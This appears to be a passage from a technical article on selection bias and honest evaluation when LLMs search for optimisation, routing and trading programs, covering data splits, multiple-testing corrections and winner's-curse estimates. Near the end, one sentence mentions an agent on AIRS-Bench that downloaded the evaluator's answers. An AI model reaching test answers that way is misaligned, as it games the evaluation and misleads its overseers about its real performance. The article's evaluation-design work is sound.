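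Grouping also reduces the evidence in a test set. Suppose the 196 test maps come from 14 days with 14 maps each, and the difference between the two programs' scores has a correlation of 0.2 between maps from the same day. The variance of the average difference is then 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6 times as large as for independent maps. The 196 maps therefore provide about as much evidence as 54 independent maps, and the smallest gain that can be reliably detected rises from 0.01 to 0.019. Adding days would help far more than adding maps to the same days.

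The right unit for dividing the instances depends on how the firm will use the program. If the program will run next month in the same city, the firm can search on earlier months and test on later ones. It is better to freeze the program before collecting the test maps, so that nobody can have used them. If the program will run in other cities, the firm has to hold out whole cities. For generated instances, the equivalent units are the generator, its settings and the problem size. A new random seed alone does not count as a new source.

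In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) divided the data by a different unit in each application. Their coding agents write kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs are. A standard statistical method uses these kernels to make predictions. For predicting blood glucose in simulated patients, they used 10 children for the search, 10 adolescents for the final choice and 10 adults for the test. For enzyme reactions, they tested on five reaction mechanisms outside the ten families used in the search. For greenhouse-gas records, they tested on three gases not used in the search.

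When the held-out units are large, there are few of them. In their experiments on standard mathematical test functions, Suwandi and colleagues used 60 test tasks from only six families of functions. The 60 tasks give a fairly precise average for those six families, but the sample size for a claim about families in general is closer to six.

### Cross-validation and its cost

When instances are scarce, dividing them four ways leaves each set small. Cross-validation is the usual way to get more out of limited data. It divides the data into, say, five parts, fits a model on four and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. Every instance contributes to the score, and no model is scored on data it was fitted to.

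A finished program often has nothing to fit, so five-fold cross-validation just gives its mean score on all the instances. Cross-validation makes more sense for distribution-aware programming, in which an analysis program condenses the training instances into a summary for the solver. The evaluator could build a new summary from each four-fifths of the instances and score the solver on the rest. But if the LLM read all the instances while writing the code, the held-out fifth has already influenced the program. To prevent this, the LLM would have to write the program again for each split, without seeing the held-out instances.

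Cross-validation also fails to protect against adaptive reuse. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on only 32 of them. The agent had results from six models. Each method was fitted on five and tested on the sixth, with each model held out in turn, and the agent received the average error. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With only six errors to average, the agent found methods that fitted all six models almost perfectly.

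The problem is well known from tuning machine-learning models. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reviews earlier work on it, including a 2010 study by Cawley and Talbot, who found on synthetic data that continued tuning could improve the validation score while performance on new data got worse.

Nested cross-validation gives an estimate free of selection bias by running the whole search inside an outer loop. The loop sets aside one part of the data, runs the search on the rest and scores the winner on the part set aside, then repeats this for each part. No search has access to the data used to score its winner.

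Nested cross-validation is expensive and slow for LLM-driven search. One run of the vehicle-routing search cost about $110 in LLM charges and took 22 hours. Five outer runs and a final run on all the data would cost about $660 and take more than five days if run one after another. The five outer runs would also produce five different programs, so their average score would measure the search procedure, not the program the firm will use. Nested cross-validation is therefore more useful to a researcher comparing search methods than to a firm that needs a performance estimate for one program.

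Schneider and colleagues used records from seven large studies to measure how much tuning can lose. They compared each run's final choice of setting with the best of its earlier choices. This measure is narrower than selection loss because it ignores settings that never led on validation. They left out runs in which no chosen setting clearly improved on the first one. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice was the best so far. In about 10%, it was worse than the run's first setting.

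In one of these studies, five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds of such a loss by about 38% compared with a single validation split. Using 5,000 data points instead of 500 reduced them by about 47%. Repeated cross-validation requires 25 fits per setting instead of one, so Schneider and colleagues suggest methods that stop evaluating weak candidates early, much as the two-step scoring above does.

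Their review also cites a 2018 study of 118 datasets in which Lévesque found that holding out a separate set for the final choice made results worse, because it left less data for the search. A firm with a map generator can avoid this problem by creating as many maps as it needs. A firm with only 100 real maps might do better to skip the shortlist stage, choose the program by its score on the search maps, and keep the rest for the test. The choice may be somewhat worse, but the reported gain will still be unbiased.

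### Shortlists and sealed tests in practice

Wang and colleagues' vehicle-routing search shows the uses and limits of re-scoring a shortlist. Each program improves an existing set of delivery routes by choosing groups of routes for a solver to rework. Its score is the percentage reduction in total distance. GPT-6 Astra made 157 proposals, which the search scored on 90 instances with 500 customers each. The researchers then froze the twelve programs with the highest full scores and scored them on 90 new instances of the same kind, this time with three random seeds per instance.

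The programs' order changed considerably between search and validation, with a rank correlation of only 0.39. Program 135, which had been eighth in the search, came first on validation. The researchers chose it as planned and tested it on seven panels. After seeing the results, they also tested the programs that had come second and third. The table gives the percentage reductions.

| Program | Search | Validation | Test, same kind of instance | Test, new kind, 1,000 customers |
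|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 5.33 | 5.24 | 5.20 | 4.10 |
| 143 | 5.35 | 5.20 | 5.26 | 4.25 |
| 147 | 5.35 | 5.18 | 5.23 | 4.24 |

Both runners-up beat the chosen program on all seven panels. This is weaker evidence than seven independent wins, because six of the panels use only three sets of instances, each with two solvers. Still, the same-kind test alone used 270 instances, three times as many as validation. From validation to that test, the runners-up gained about 0.05 points and the chosen program lost 0.04, as one would expect if it had ranked first partly by luck.

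The published intervals imply that the difference between program 135 and a simple baseline had a standard deviation of about 0.27 points across instances. If the difference between two shortlisted programs varies by a similar amount, a comparison on 90 instances has a standard error of roughly 0.028 points. The winner led on validation by 0.04 points, or 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference when the winner is the best of twelve.

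A larger validation panel would have helped, but the apparent loss from choosing the wrong program was only about 0.05 points on the same kind of instance and at most 0.15 on the others. Shortlisted programs usually perform similarly, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. A user could sensibly switch to program 143 now, but would need a new test to get an unbiased estimate of its performance.

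How program 135 compared with two neural networks trained for the task also depended on the kind of test instance. It did slightly worse than both on instances like those in the search, but beat both at all three sizes on the new kind with the solver used in the search. However, it did not clearly beat a simple hand-written rule on any of the new panels, so it may have beaten the networks mainly because they do poorly outside their training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that future searches validate the shortlist on the kinds, sizes and solvers expected in use.

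Suwandi and colleagues separated the stages more strictly. Their search scored kernels only on training tasks. They then chose among all the accepted programs by validation score alone, and looked at the test results once, after fixing the choice. Because the search never used the validation tasks, the finite-class bound has to cover only the programs that reached validation. One run had 10 such programs and 50 validation tasks, which gives 95% confidence that the chosen kernel's true error was within 0.49 of the best kernel's, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. Like the earlier bounds, this one is too loose to be useful at this sample size.

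The actual result was much better. The kernel with the lowest validation error also had the lowest test error of the ten, and the other nine ranked in almost the same order on both sets. It beat a widely used standard kernel by 0.011 on both validation and test, so validation did not measurably overstate its advantage. The ten kernels' validation errors ranged from 0.540 to 0.647, a wide spread compared with the noise, whereas the twelve routing programs were nearly tied.

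A person later revised this kernel and lowered its error on the held-out tasks by a further 5.7%. Those tasks are an unbiased test of the revised kernel only if nobody used the earlier test results to revise it. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, the kernel that performed best on one test gas did worse than the validated choice on every test window for the other two, which shows the danger of choosing on test data.

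### Benchmarks and competitions

Benchmarks that compare search methods have to protect their test instances from many users at once. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) collects 36 optimisation problems, each with a development set and a test set. An agent can read the development instances and submit programs to be scored on them. After 64 attempts, the program with the best development score is scored on the hidden test set. The development set therefore serves as the training, search and shortlist sets. Using one set for all three may lead to a worse choice of program, but the agent's search does not inflate the chosen program's test score.

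The test set can still become a selection set if readers use its scores to choose an agent. Sun and colleagues tested 15 LLMs and 9 agent designs, and a reader might adopt FunSearch because it had the highest average score, 0.842. Averaging over 36 problems limits the effect of luck on that choice. Most of the problems also come from a public library that dates from 1990, so an agent's LLM may have seen the instances in training even if the agent cannot access the test files.

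*The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for systems that design optimisation algorithms, with a qualifying stage that opens on 4 January 2027. Teams develop their algorithms on public instances, which never count towards the score. In the main track, the organisers run the submitted code on private instances. The 60 problems come in four weekly rounds of 15, and a team can submit once a day.

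The submission with the best score on the private instances counts in each round, so the same instances are used both to choose a submission and to measure it. Teams also see their score on each private instance, so they can use one day's results to write the next day's code. The organisers withhold logs, running times and objective values, which could reveal the instances. The daily limit restricts how much a team can learn, but the qualifying scores will still tend to be somewhat too high.

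The rule that all 15 problem scores for a round must come from the same submission reduces this inflation, because it stops a team from combining its best result on each problem. Suppose a team makes seven equally good submissions, and luck in the choice of instances gives each problem score an independent standard error of 0.02. Picking the best result for each problem would inflate the round score by about 0.027. Picking the best whole submission inflates it by about 0.007, because luck on different problems partly cancels.

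The final, from 8 to 14 February, uses new problems from outside the published benchmark and ranks teams on a private dataset. Finalists in the main track must also hand in the source code of the system that wrote their algorithms. Luck in qualifying can affect who reaches the final, but an algorithm tailored to the qualifying instances will be no use there.

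## Correcting the reported score and testing the claimed improvement

After a search, a team needs to estimate the winning program's true performance, because its validation score is probably too high. Testing whether the winner beats a baseline, usually the starting program, is a separate task. A program that truly gains 0.04 over the baseline might show a gain of 0.10 on the validation set, in which case the improvement is real but overstated.

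Teams can use a large set of unused test instances both to correct the reported score and to test the claimed improvement. Teams without such a set have to work from the scores they already have. Several statistical corrections are available to them, and each relies on an assumption about how the search produced its candidates.

### Dividing the error rate among the candidates

A significance test at the 5% level wrongly passes, on average, one in 20 programs that are no better than the starting program. If the routing firm tests 200 such programs, about ten will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates, so each program must pass at the 0.025% level. The chance of wrongly passing at least one program, called the family-wise error rate, is then at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%. This limit holds whether or not the candidates resemble one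 another.

Suppose the difference in quality between a candidate and the starting program has a standard deviation σ_d of 0.10 across maps. To pass, a program needs a measured gain of at least

z · σ_d / √n,

where z is the number of standard errors that the chosen level requires.

| Test at the one-sided 5% level | Maps | z | Measured gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program fixed in advance | 32 | 1.64 | 0.029 |
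| Best of 200 fixed in advance, Bonferroni | 32 | 3.48 | 0.062 |
| Best of 200 fixed in advance, Bonferroni | 500 | 3.48 | 0.016 |
| One frozen program on new maps | 500 | 1.64 | 0.007 |

To count as an improvement, the frozen program needs about an eighth of the gain on 500 maps that the best of 200 programs needs on 32. Using more maps reduces the required gain by a factor of four, and testing one program instead of 200 reduces it by a factor of two. Running the frozen program and the starting program on 500 maps takes 1,000 runs, compared with 6,400 to score 200 programs on 32 maps.

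These figures treat σ_d as known. If the firm estimates it from the same 32 maps, it should replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which allows for error in that estimate. The gain needed by the best of 200 then rises from 0.062 to about 0.069.

A program's measured gain can still be too high after it passes the test. A program with a true gain of 0.04 has an 11% chance of clearing the 0.062 threshold on 32 maps. When it does, its measured gain averages 0.070, because it passes only when the sample of maps happens to favor it. Subtracting the threshold from the winner's measured gain gives a cautious lower limit on the true gain. If the measured gain is 0.09, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the true gain is at least 0.09 − 0.062, or 0.028.

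Holm's method improves on Bonferroni when the firm wants to know which of several programs beat the baseline. It sorts the programs by p-value, the probability of a gain at least that large if the program were no better than the baseline. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/N, the next below 0.05/(N − 1), and so on until one fails. Suppose three shortlisted programs have p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040. Bonferroni requires each p-value to be below 0.0167, so only the first program passes. Holm's limits are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass.

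Holm's method still keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. If m programs are truly no better than the baseline, at least m programs remain to be tested when the method reaches the first of them, so the p-value limit is at most 5%/m. The chance that any of the m programs has a p-value below that limit is at most 5%. For the top program alone, Holm's method gives the same answer as Bonferroni.

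### Tests based on the largest gain

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when candidates tend to do well and badly on the same maps. Measured gains are usually correlated even when the programs are different, because the firm subtracts the same starting program's score from every candidate's score. If the errors in all the programs' scores are independent and equal in size, any two gains have a correlation of 0.5.

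For 32 maps and the same σ_d, the table shows the gain that the best of 200 useless programs would exceed in only 5% of searches.

| Correlation between measured gains | Gain needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.057 |
| 0.75 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.029 |

A test can take advantage of this correlation without anyone having to specify it. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, developed such a test for economic forecasting. Data snooping is White's term for using the same data more than once to choose or test models, which forecasters can hardly avoid because they have only one history to study. For the routing firm, the Reality Check would work as follows:

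1. Record each candidate's gain over the starting program on every validation map, and note the highest average gain.
2. Draw 32 maps at random from the 32, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate each candidate's average gain on the drawn maps and subtract its original average gain. The result shows how much luck alone can move that candidate.
4. Record the highest of these values across all candidates.
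5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the recorded value is at least as high as the original best gain.

Every candidate is scored on the same drawn maps, so the scores of candidates that do well on the same maps rise and fall together, as they did in the search. If maps from the same day are alike, the firm should draw whole days of maps. For the test, the firm must also store the losing candidates' scores on every map, which many searches discard.

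Very bad candidates can make the Reality Check too strict. Suppose one program crashes on half the maps and loses 0.85 on each of them. Its average gain then has a standard error of about 0.075. Step 3 removes its average but keeps its large variation, so the program raises the gain needed to about 0.12, although it had no chance of winning. Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) fixes this by dividing each candidate's gain by its standard error and by leaving out very bad candidates when calculating how large a gain luck could produce. The lecture notes *AFE Week 4 handout* point out that the second change can be ignored only if no model is very poor, which may be hard to ensure when software generates the models. LLM-written programs that crash or return invalid routes are examples of very poor models.

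Software for both tests is freely available. According to the *Module Reference* for arch, a Python package for financial statistics, Hansen's test accounts for dependence between the models' losses and for the number of models considered. Stepwise versions identify further programs that beat the baseline, much as Holm's method extends Bonferroni. All of these tests use the sample itself to estimate how much improvement chance alone could produce, so 32 maps are a weak basis for them when failures are rare.

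### Why the number of programs tried is the wrong count

The Bonferroni calculation gives each of the 200 programs a 0.025% chance of passing by luck, which is correct only for programs fixed in advance. With adaptive reuse, the LLM builds later programs on earlier ones that scored well on the same maps, so the later programs are more likely to pass by luck.

The Bonferroni correction can fail badly, as it does in the route-direction search described earlier. After 32 comparisons, the program drove every validation map in its better direction and gained an average of 0.10 over the starting program, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 across maps. The correction for 32 candidates requires a gain of only about 0.05, so the program passes almost every time even though its true gain is zero.

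A valid correction would have to count every program that the feedback could have led to, as the bound based on bits of feedback does. With 32 yes-or-no answers, that is about 4.3 billion programs, which raises the gain needed above 0.10. The Reality Check has the same weakness because it can redraw scores only for the programs that exist, not for those the LLM would have written after seeing other scores.

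Testing on new instances removes the problem. Once the firm has frozen a single program, the test has only one candidate, regardless of how many programs the search tried or how it wrote them. If the firm freezes ten programs and tests them all on 500 new maps, there are ten candidates, and the best of them needs a gain of about 0.012.

### Shrinking the winner's score

A team first has to decide what it wants to estimate. *Valuing Winners* notes that people use "winner's curse" for three different quantities: inflation, selection loss, and the gap between the top score and the best candidate's true performance. A firm that is about to use the winner needs to correct for inflation, because it wants to know how well that program will do.

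The crudest correction uses the formula for the expected maximum to subtract the luck expected in the best of N equal candidates. It subtracts too much when candidates differ in merit or share errors. In the earlier example, where merit and luck varied equally, it would subtract 0.044 from the best of 100 scores, but the inflation was only 0.031. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* compared six ways to report the best of many prompts, including no correction, a split of the data and a bootstrap. Subtracting the expected luck for the full number of prompts was worse than no correction, but subtracting it for a much smaller effective number gave an average squared error at least as low as any other method's.

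Shrinkage instead moves the winner's score towards the average of all candidates:

corrected score = average + real share × (top score − average).

The real share is the fraction of the winner's lead that comes from merit. The earlier formula for candidates that differ in merit gives its value, and a team can estimate it by comparing the observed spread of scores with the spread that luck alone would produce. In the earlier example, half of the lead was real, so the correction would lower a top score of 0.913 among programs that average 0.85 to about 0.88.

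The formula contains no explicit correction for the number of candidates. If true performance follows the assumed distribution, programs that score 0.913 have an average true performance of about 0.88, whether or not they won. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024) applies this argument to companies that add up the measured effects of features they launched after successful experiments. Ordinary estimates overstate the total effect, but Bayesian estimates do not if the company's assumed distribution of true effects is correct.

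That condition is hard to meet because a few programs that always crash are enough to distort the estimated real share, and shrinkage then barely changes the winner's score. Removing such programs before the calculation helps. Shrinkage also does not correct for luck that all candidates share, which is one reason Hu and Tang's version was unreliable for single runs.

### Inference on winners

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and confidence intervals that need no assumption about how true performance is distributed across programs. Its conditional method accounts for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 0.89, the winning program could only have won by scoring above 0.89. The method therefore removes the part below 0.89 from the bell curve of the program's possible scores, then finds the true performance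 at which the observed score would be the median of what remains. The resulting estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

The size of the correction depends on how far ahead the winner was. The table assumes independent errors and the usual standard error of 0.0177.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Lead in standard errors | Amount subtracted from the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.121 |
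| 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.019 |
| 0.018 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 0.035 | 2 | less than 0.001 |

The method sensibly leaves a clear winner's score unchanged. When the top scores are close, as they often are late in a program search, it produces an implausibly large correction. Its estimates are still equally likely to be too high or too low, but in these cases they vary widely.

Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It limits the correction by combining the conditional calculation with a wider interval that covers all candidates at once. For 100 candidates at 99.5% confidence, the wider interval extends about four standard errors either side of the score. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains that the hybrid weakens the guarantee, because its intervals contain the true score 95% of the time over all possible winners, but not necessarily for each particular winner.

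An application to housing policy shows the difference. Andrews and colleagues chose neighbourhoods in 50 US regions by their estimated effect on children's later income. The table gives the estimated benefit of those neighbourhoods, averaged over the regions, in percentile points of adult income.

| Method | Estimated benefit | Width of confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
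| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

Shrinkage can produce unreliable intervals. In simulations based on the same data, intervals from the usual normal model of merit contained the true value only 1% of the time in some regions and just over 80% in others.

A second application is closer to choosing one LLM-written program. In the 1980s, 13 US sites tested job training for high-school dropouts, and only one, in San Jose, showed a large effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. A later attempt to copy it at 12 other sites failed. Simulations based on the 13 estimates showed that the best site's effect would be overestimated about 85% of the time, and that an ordinary 95% interval would contain the true effect only about 80% of the time. But the correction hardly changed the San Jose estimate, because that site was so far ahead of the others, so luck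 alone did not explain why the later attempt failed.

In these simulations, choosing a site on half of the data and estimating its effect on the other half reduced the average true effect of the chosen site by more than 25%, compared with choosing on all of the data. Inference on winners is most useful when data are this scarce and nobody can collect more. A routing firm with a map generator has little reason to use it, because the firm can test the chosen program on new maps.

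Later methods aim for narrower intervals. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticises the hybrid method because its intervals stay somewhat too wide even when the winner is obvious, and offers intervals that adapt to the size of the lead. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a small amount of random noise to the selection. They report shorter intervals than earlier methods and choices almost as good as picking the top scorers, and they suggest using the method for top-ranked models on leaderboards.

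Andrews and colleagues' method assumes a fixed list of candidates whose scores have roughly normal errors. It suits the scores of ten frozen programs on new shortlist maps, but not the scores that guided an LLM's search.

### SIREN and the value of a shortlist

SIREN, the method of Zhang and colleagues for scoring a shortlist on a pool of unused items, estimates something different again. After the search, the steps are:

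1. Freeze the shortlist. In the main experiments it held six or ten candidates.
2. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every candidate on the scoring half and turn the scores into weights.
4. Score every candidate on the held-out half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in all, and average the results.

The weights come from the softmax function, which gives candidate k with score s_k a weight of

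exp(s_k/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole shortlist. The setting τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Suppose three routing programs score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. At τ = 1, the value in the main experiments, their weights are 35%, 33% and 32%. At τ = 0.01, the first gets 99%.

Smooth weights make it possible to calculate a confidence interval. If step 3 picked the top scorer instead, a tiny change in the scores could switch the estimate from one candidate to another, and standard interval formulas do not account for such jumps. In simulations with two candidates of slightly different merit, nominal 95% intervals based on picking the top scorer contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With softmax weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

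The interval comes from a bootstrap. Each item in the pool affects the estimate through both the held-out scores and the weights, and Zhang and colleagues derived a formula for its total contribution. They multiply the contributions by random numbers from a normal distribution, add them up, and repeat this 2,000 times to see how much the estimate could vary. The bootstrap does not require rerunning the search or the candidates.

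In simulations with 500 items and 50 equally good candidates, the top score was 4.0 points too high, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.3 points of the truth. In simulated comparisons between a system with 50 candidates and an equally good one with three, the first had the higher top score 94% of the time. In a related simulation with 50 candidates, an ordinary 95% interval around the top score contained the truth only 49% of the time.

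The results with real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned 11 models on university-level maths and law questions, using two tuning methods and four budgets, which gave 176 combinations of model, subject, method and budget. SIREN's estimate differed from a reference value for the softmax-weighted shortlist by 0.24 points on average, while the top score differed from it by 1.85. SIREN also correctly identified whether tuning had helped in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with 109 for the top score.

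Most of that difference comes from the choice of reference. For Qwen2.5-7B on maths with the smallest budget, the best prompt scored 32.4%, while SIREN's estimate was 21.3% because it averaged in some poor prompts from the shortlist. Luck cannot explain the 11-point gap, since repeatedly picking a winner on one half of the pool and scoring it on the other gave 32.3%. The uncorrected score would have been more informative for someone who planned to use the best prompt.

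In a reanalysis, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target. The top score was off by 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24, and both were right about the effect of tuning in 165 of 176 cases. This comparison in turn favors the top score, because it treats the scores observed on the pool as the true ones. It therefore includes the loss from sometimes picking a second-best prompt but leaves out chance variation in the pool itself.

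Zhang and colleagues also checked SIREN against separate questions in one case, where a single model answered law questions. SIREN's estimate was 32.7%, and the same weighted shortlist scored 32.0% on the separate questions. In a test on 164 programming tasks, the candidates were one model at 18 different randomness settings. SIREN's estimates had almost no average bias relative to the weighted shortlist but were typically off by 1.4 points.

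SIREN therefore evaluates the procedure of finishing a search, keeping a shortlist and drawing one candidate at random according to the weights. That may suit a researcher who wants to compare tuning methods or budgets without favoring the one that tried more candidates. SIREN's guarantee covers one completed search, so another run could give a different result. Its estimate does not measure the performance of program 7 itself, so if the routing firm intends to use that program, it would do better to test it directly on the unused maps.

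### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Finance has a standard correction that depends on the number of trials. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, usually expressed per year. Someone who tries many strategies on past prices will find one with a high Sharpe ratio even if none of them works. The deflated Sharpe ratio allows for this by comparing the best result with a threshold close to the expected maximum of N trials:

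threshold = √V · [(1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))].

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. The deflated ratio, which lies between 0 and 1, is the confidence level at which the best strategy's Sharpe ratio exceeds the threshold, given the length of its record and the shape of its return distribution. Researchers usually require at least 0.95. For a single strategy fixed in advance, the threshold is zero.

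In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied this correction to trading strategies that an LLM assembled from approved components. The system automatically recorded every strategy it evaluated. The search used US share prices from 2017 to 2021, and Gencay kept 2022 to 2025 for testing.

With GPT-4.1, the record contained 102 trials. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. It exceeded the threshold of 1.21 by 0.48, which over five years is about 0.48 × √5 = 1.07 standard errors. This corresponds to a deflated ratio of 0.86, so the strategy failed. In the test years its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 and it earned 4.7% in total, while holding the shares earned 40.8%. The best strategy from a search with Claude Sonnet 5 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44, which fell to −0.33.

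A check based on rankings missed the first failure. It repeatedly selected the best strategy on half of the search period, ranked it on the other half, and estimated only a 1% chance that it would fall below the median. The selected strategy did keep its rank, but mostly against strategies that were losing money.

A strategy that fails the correction may still have value. In five shorter searches of 18 trials each, the chosen strategies all made money in the test years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, yet their deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29. Gencay estimates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of new data to be distinguished from chance.

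The result also depends heavily on the other trials. V includes real differences between strategies as well as luck, so trying some very bad ones raises the threshold for all of them. Holding the shares had a deflated ratio of 0.99 in an experiment with few trials and 0.45 against the 102-trial record, although its returns were identical. N counts only the strategies the system evaluated, so it is too small when earlier results shape later strategies, for the same reason as in the Bonferroni correction.

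The most serious limit of these corrections is that they do not detect leaked data. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the test period, where the leak was also present, and it passed every statistical correction, with a deflated ratio of 1.00. The corrections adjust for luck in validly measured scores, but this strategy's scores came from the leak. Gencay's system prevents such leaks by giving the LLM no component that uses future data. A search that lets an LLM write arbitrary code needs a similar barrier around the evaluator to keep programs from reaching the answers, which one agent on AIRS-Bench downloaded.

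Gencay suggests that developers of coding agents should consider the number of patches tried on visible tests when judging results on a hidden test set. This adjustment is unnecessary if the agent submits one frozen patch that was chosen without using the hidden tests. The number of patches matters when the reported score comes from the visible tests, or when several patches are run on the hidden tests.

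### What to report

Readers can judge a claimed improvement only if they know how the search used its instances. The table shows what a report should state. Its results for the routing firm are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates generated | 200 in one search of ten rounds, including 14 that crashed |
| Training instances | 64 maps, which the LLM could read |
| Validation instances | 32 maps, used in every round; the LLM saw exact scores |
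| Test instances | 500 maps from later months, used once, after the program was frozen |
| Validation scores | Starting program 0.850, winner 0.915, gain 0.065 |
| Test scores | Starting program 0.848, winner 0.868, gain 0.020 |
| 95% interval for the paired gain on the test maps | 0.011 to 0.029 |

The count of candidates should include those from abandoned searches, and the entry for test instances should include the number of programs the team tried on them. To calculate the interval, the firm subtracts the starting program's quality from the winner's on each test map. It then takes the average difference plus or minus 1.96 · σ_d/√n, which here is 0.020 ± 0.009. If several maps come from each day, the firm should first average the differences within each day and treat the days as the sample.

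In this example, the validation gain of 0.065 would have passed a Bonferroni test for 200 candidates, but the test would have been invalid because the LLM had adapted its programs to the scores. The gain on the test maps is less than a third as large, but its interval excludes zero, so the firm can claim a real improvement of about 0.02. Publishing every candidate's score on every validation map would let readers check how close the runners-up were and how similar the candidates were.
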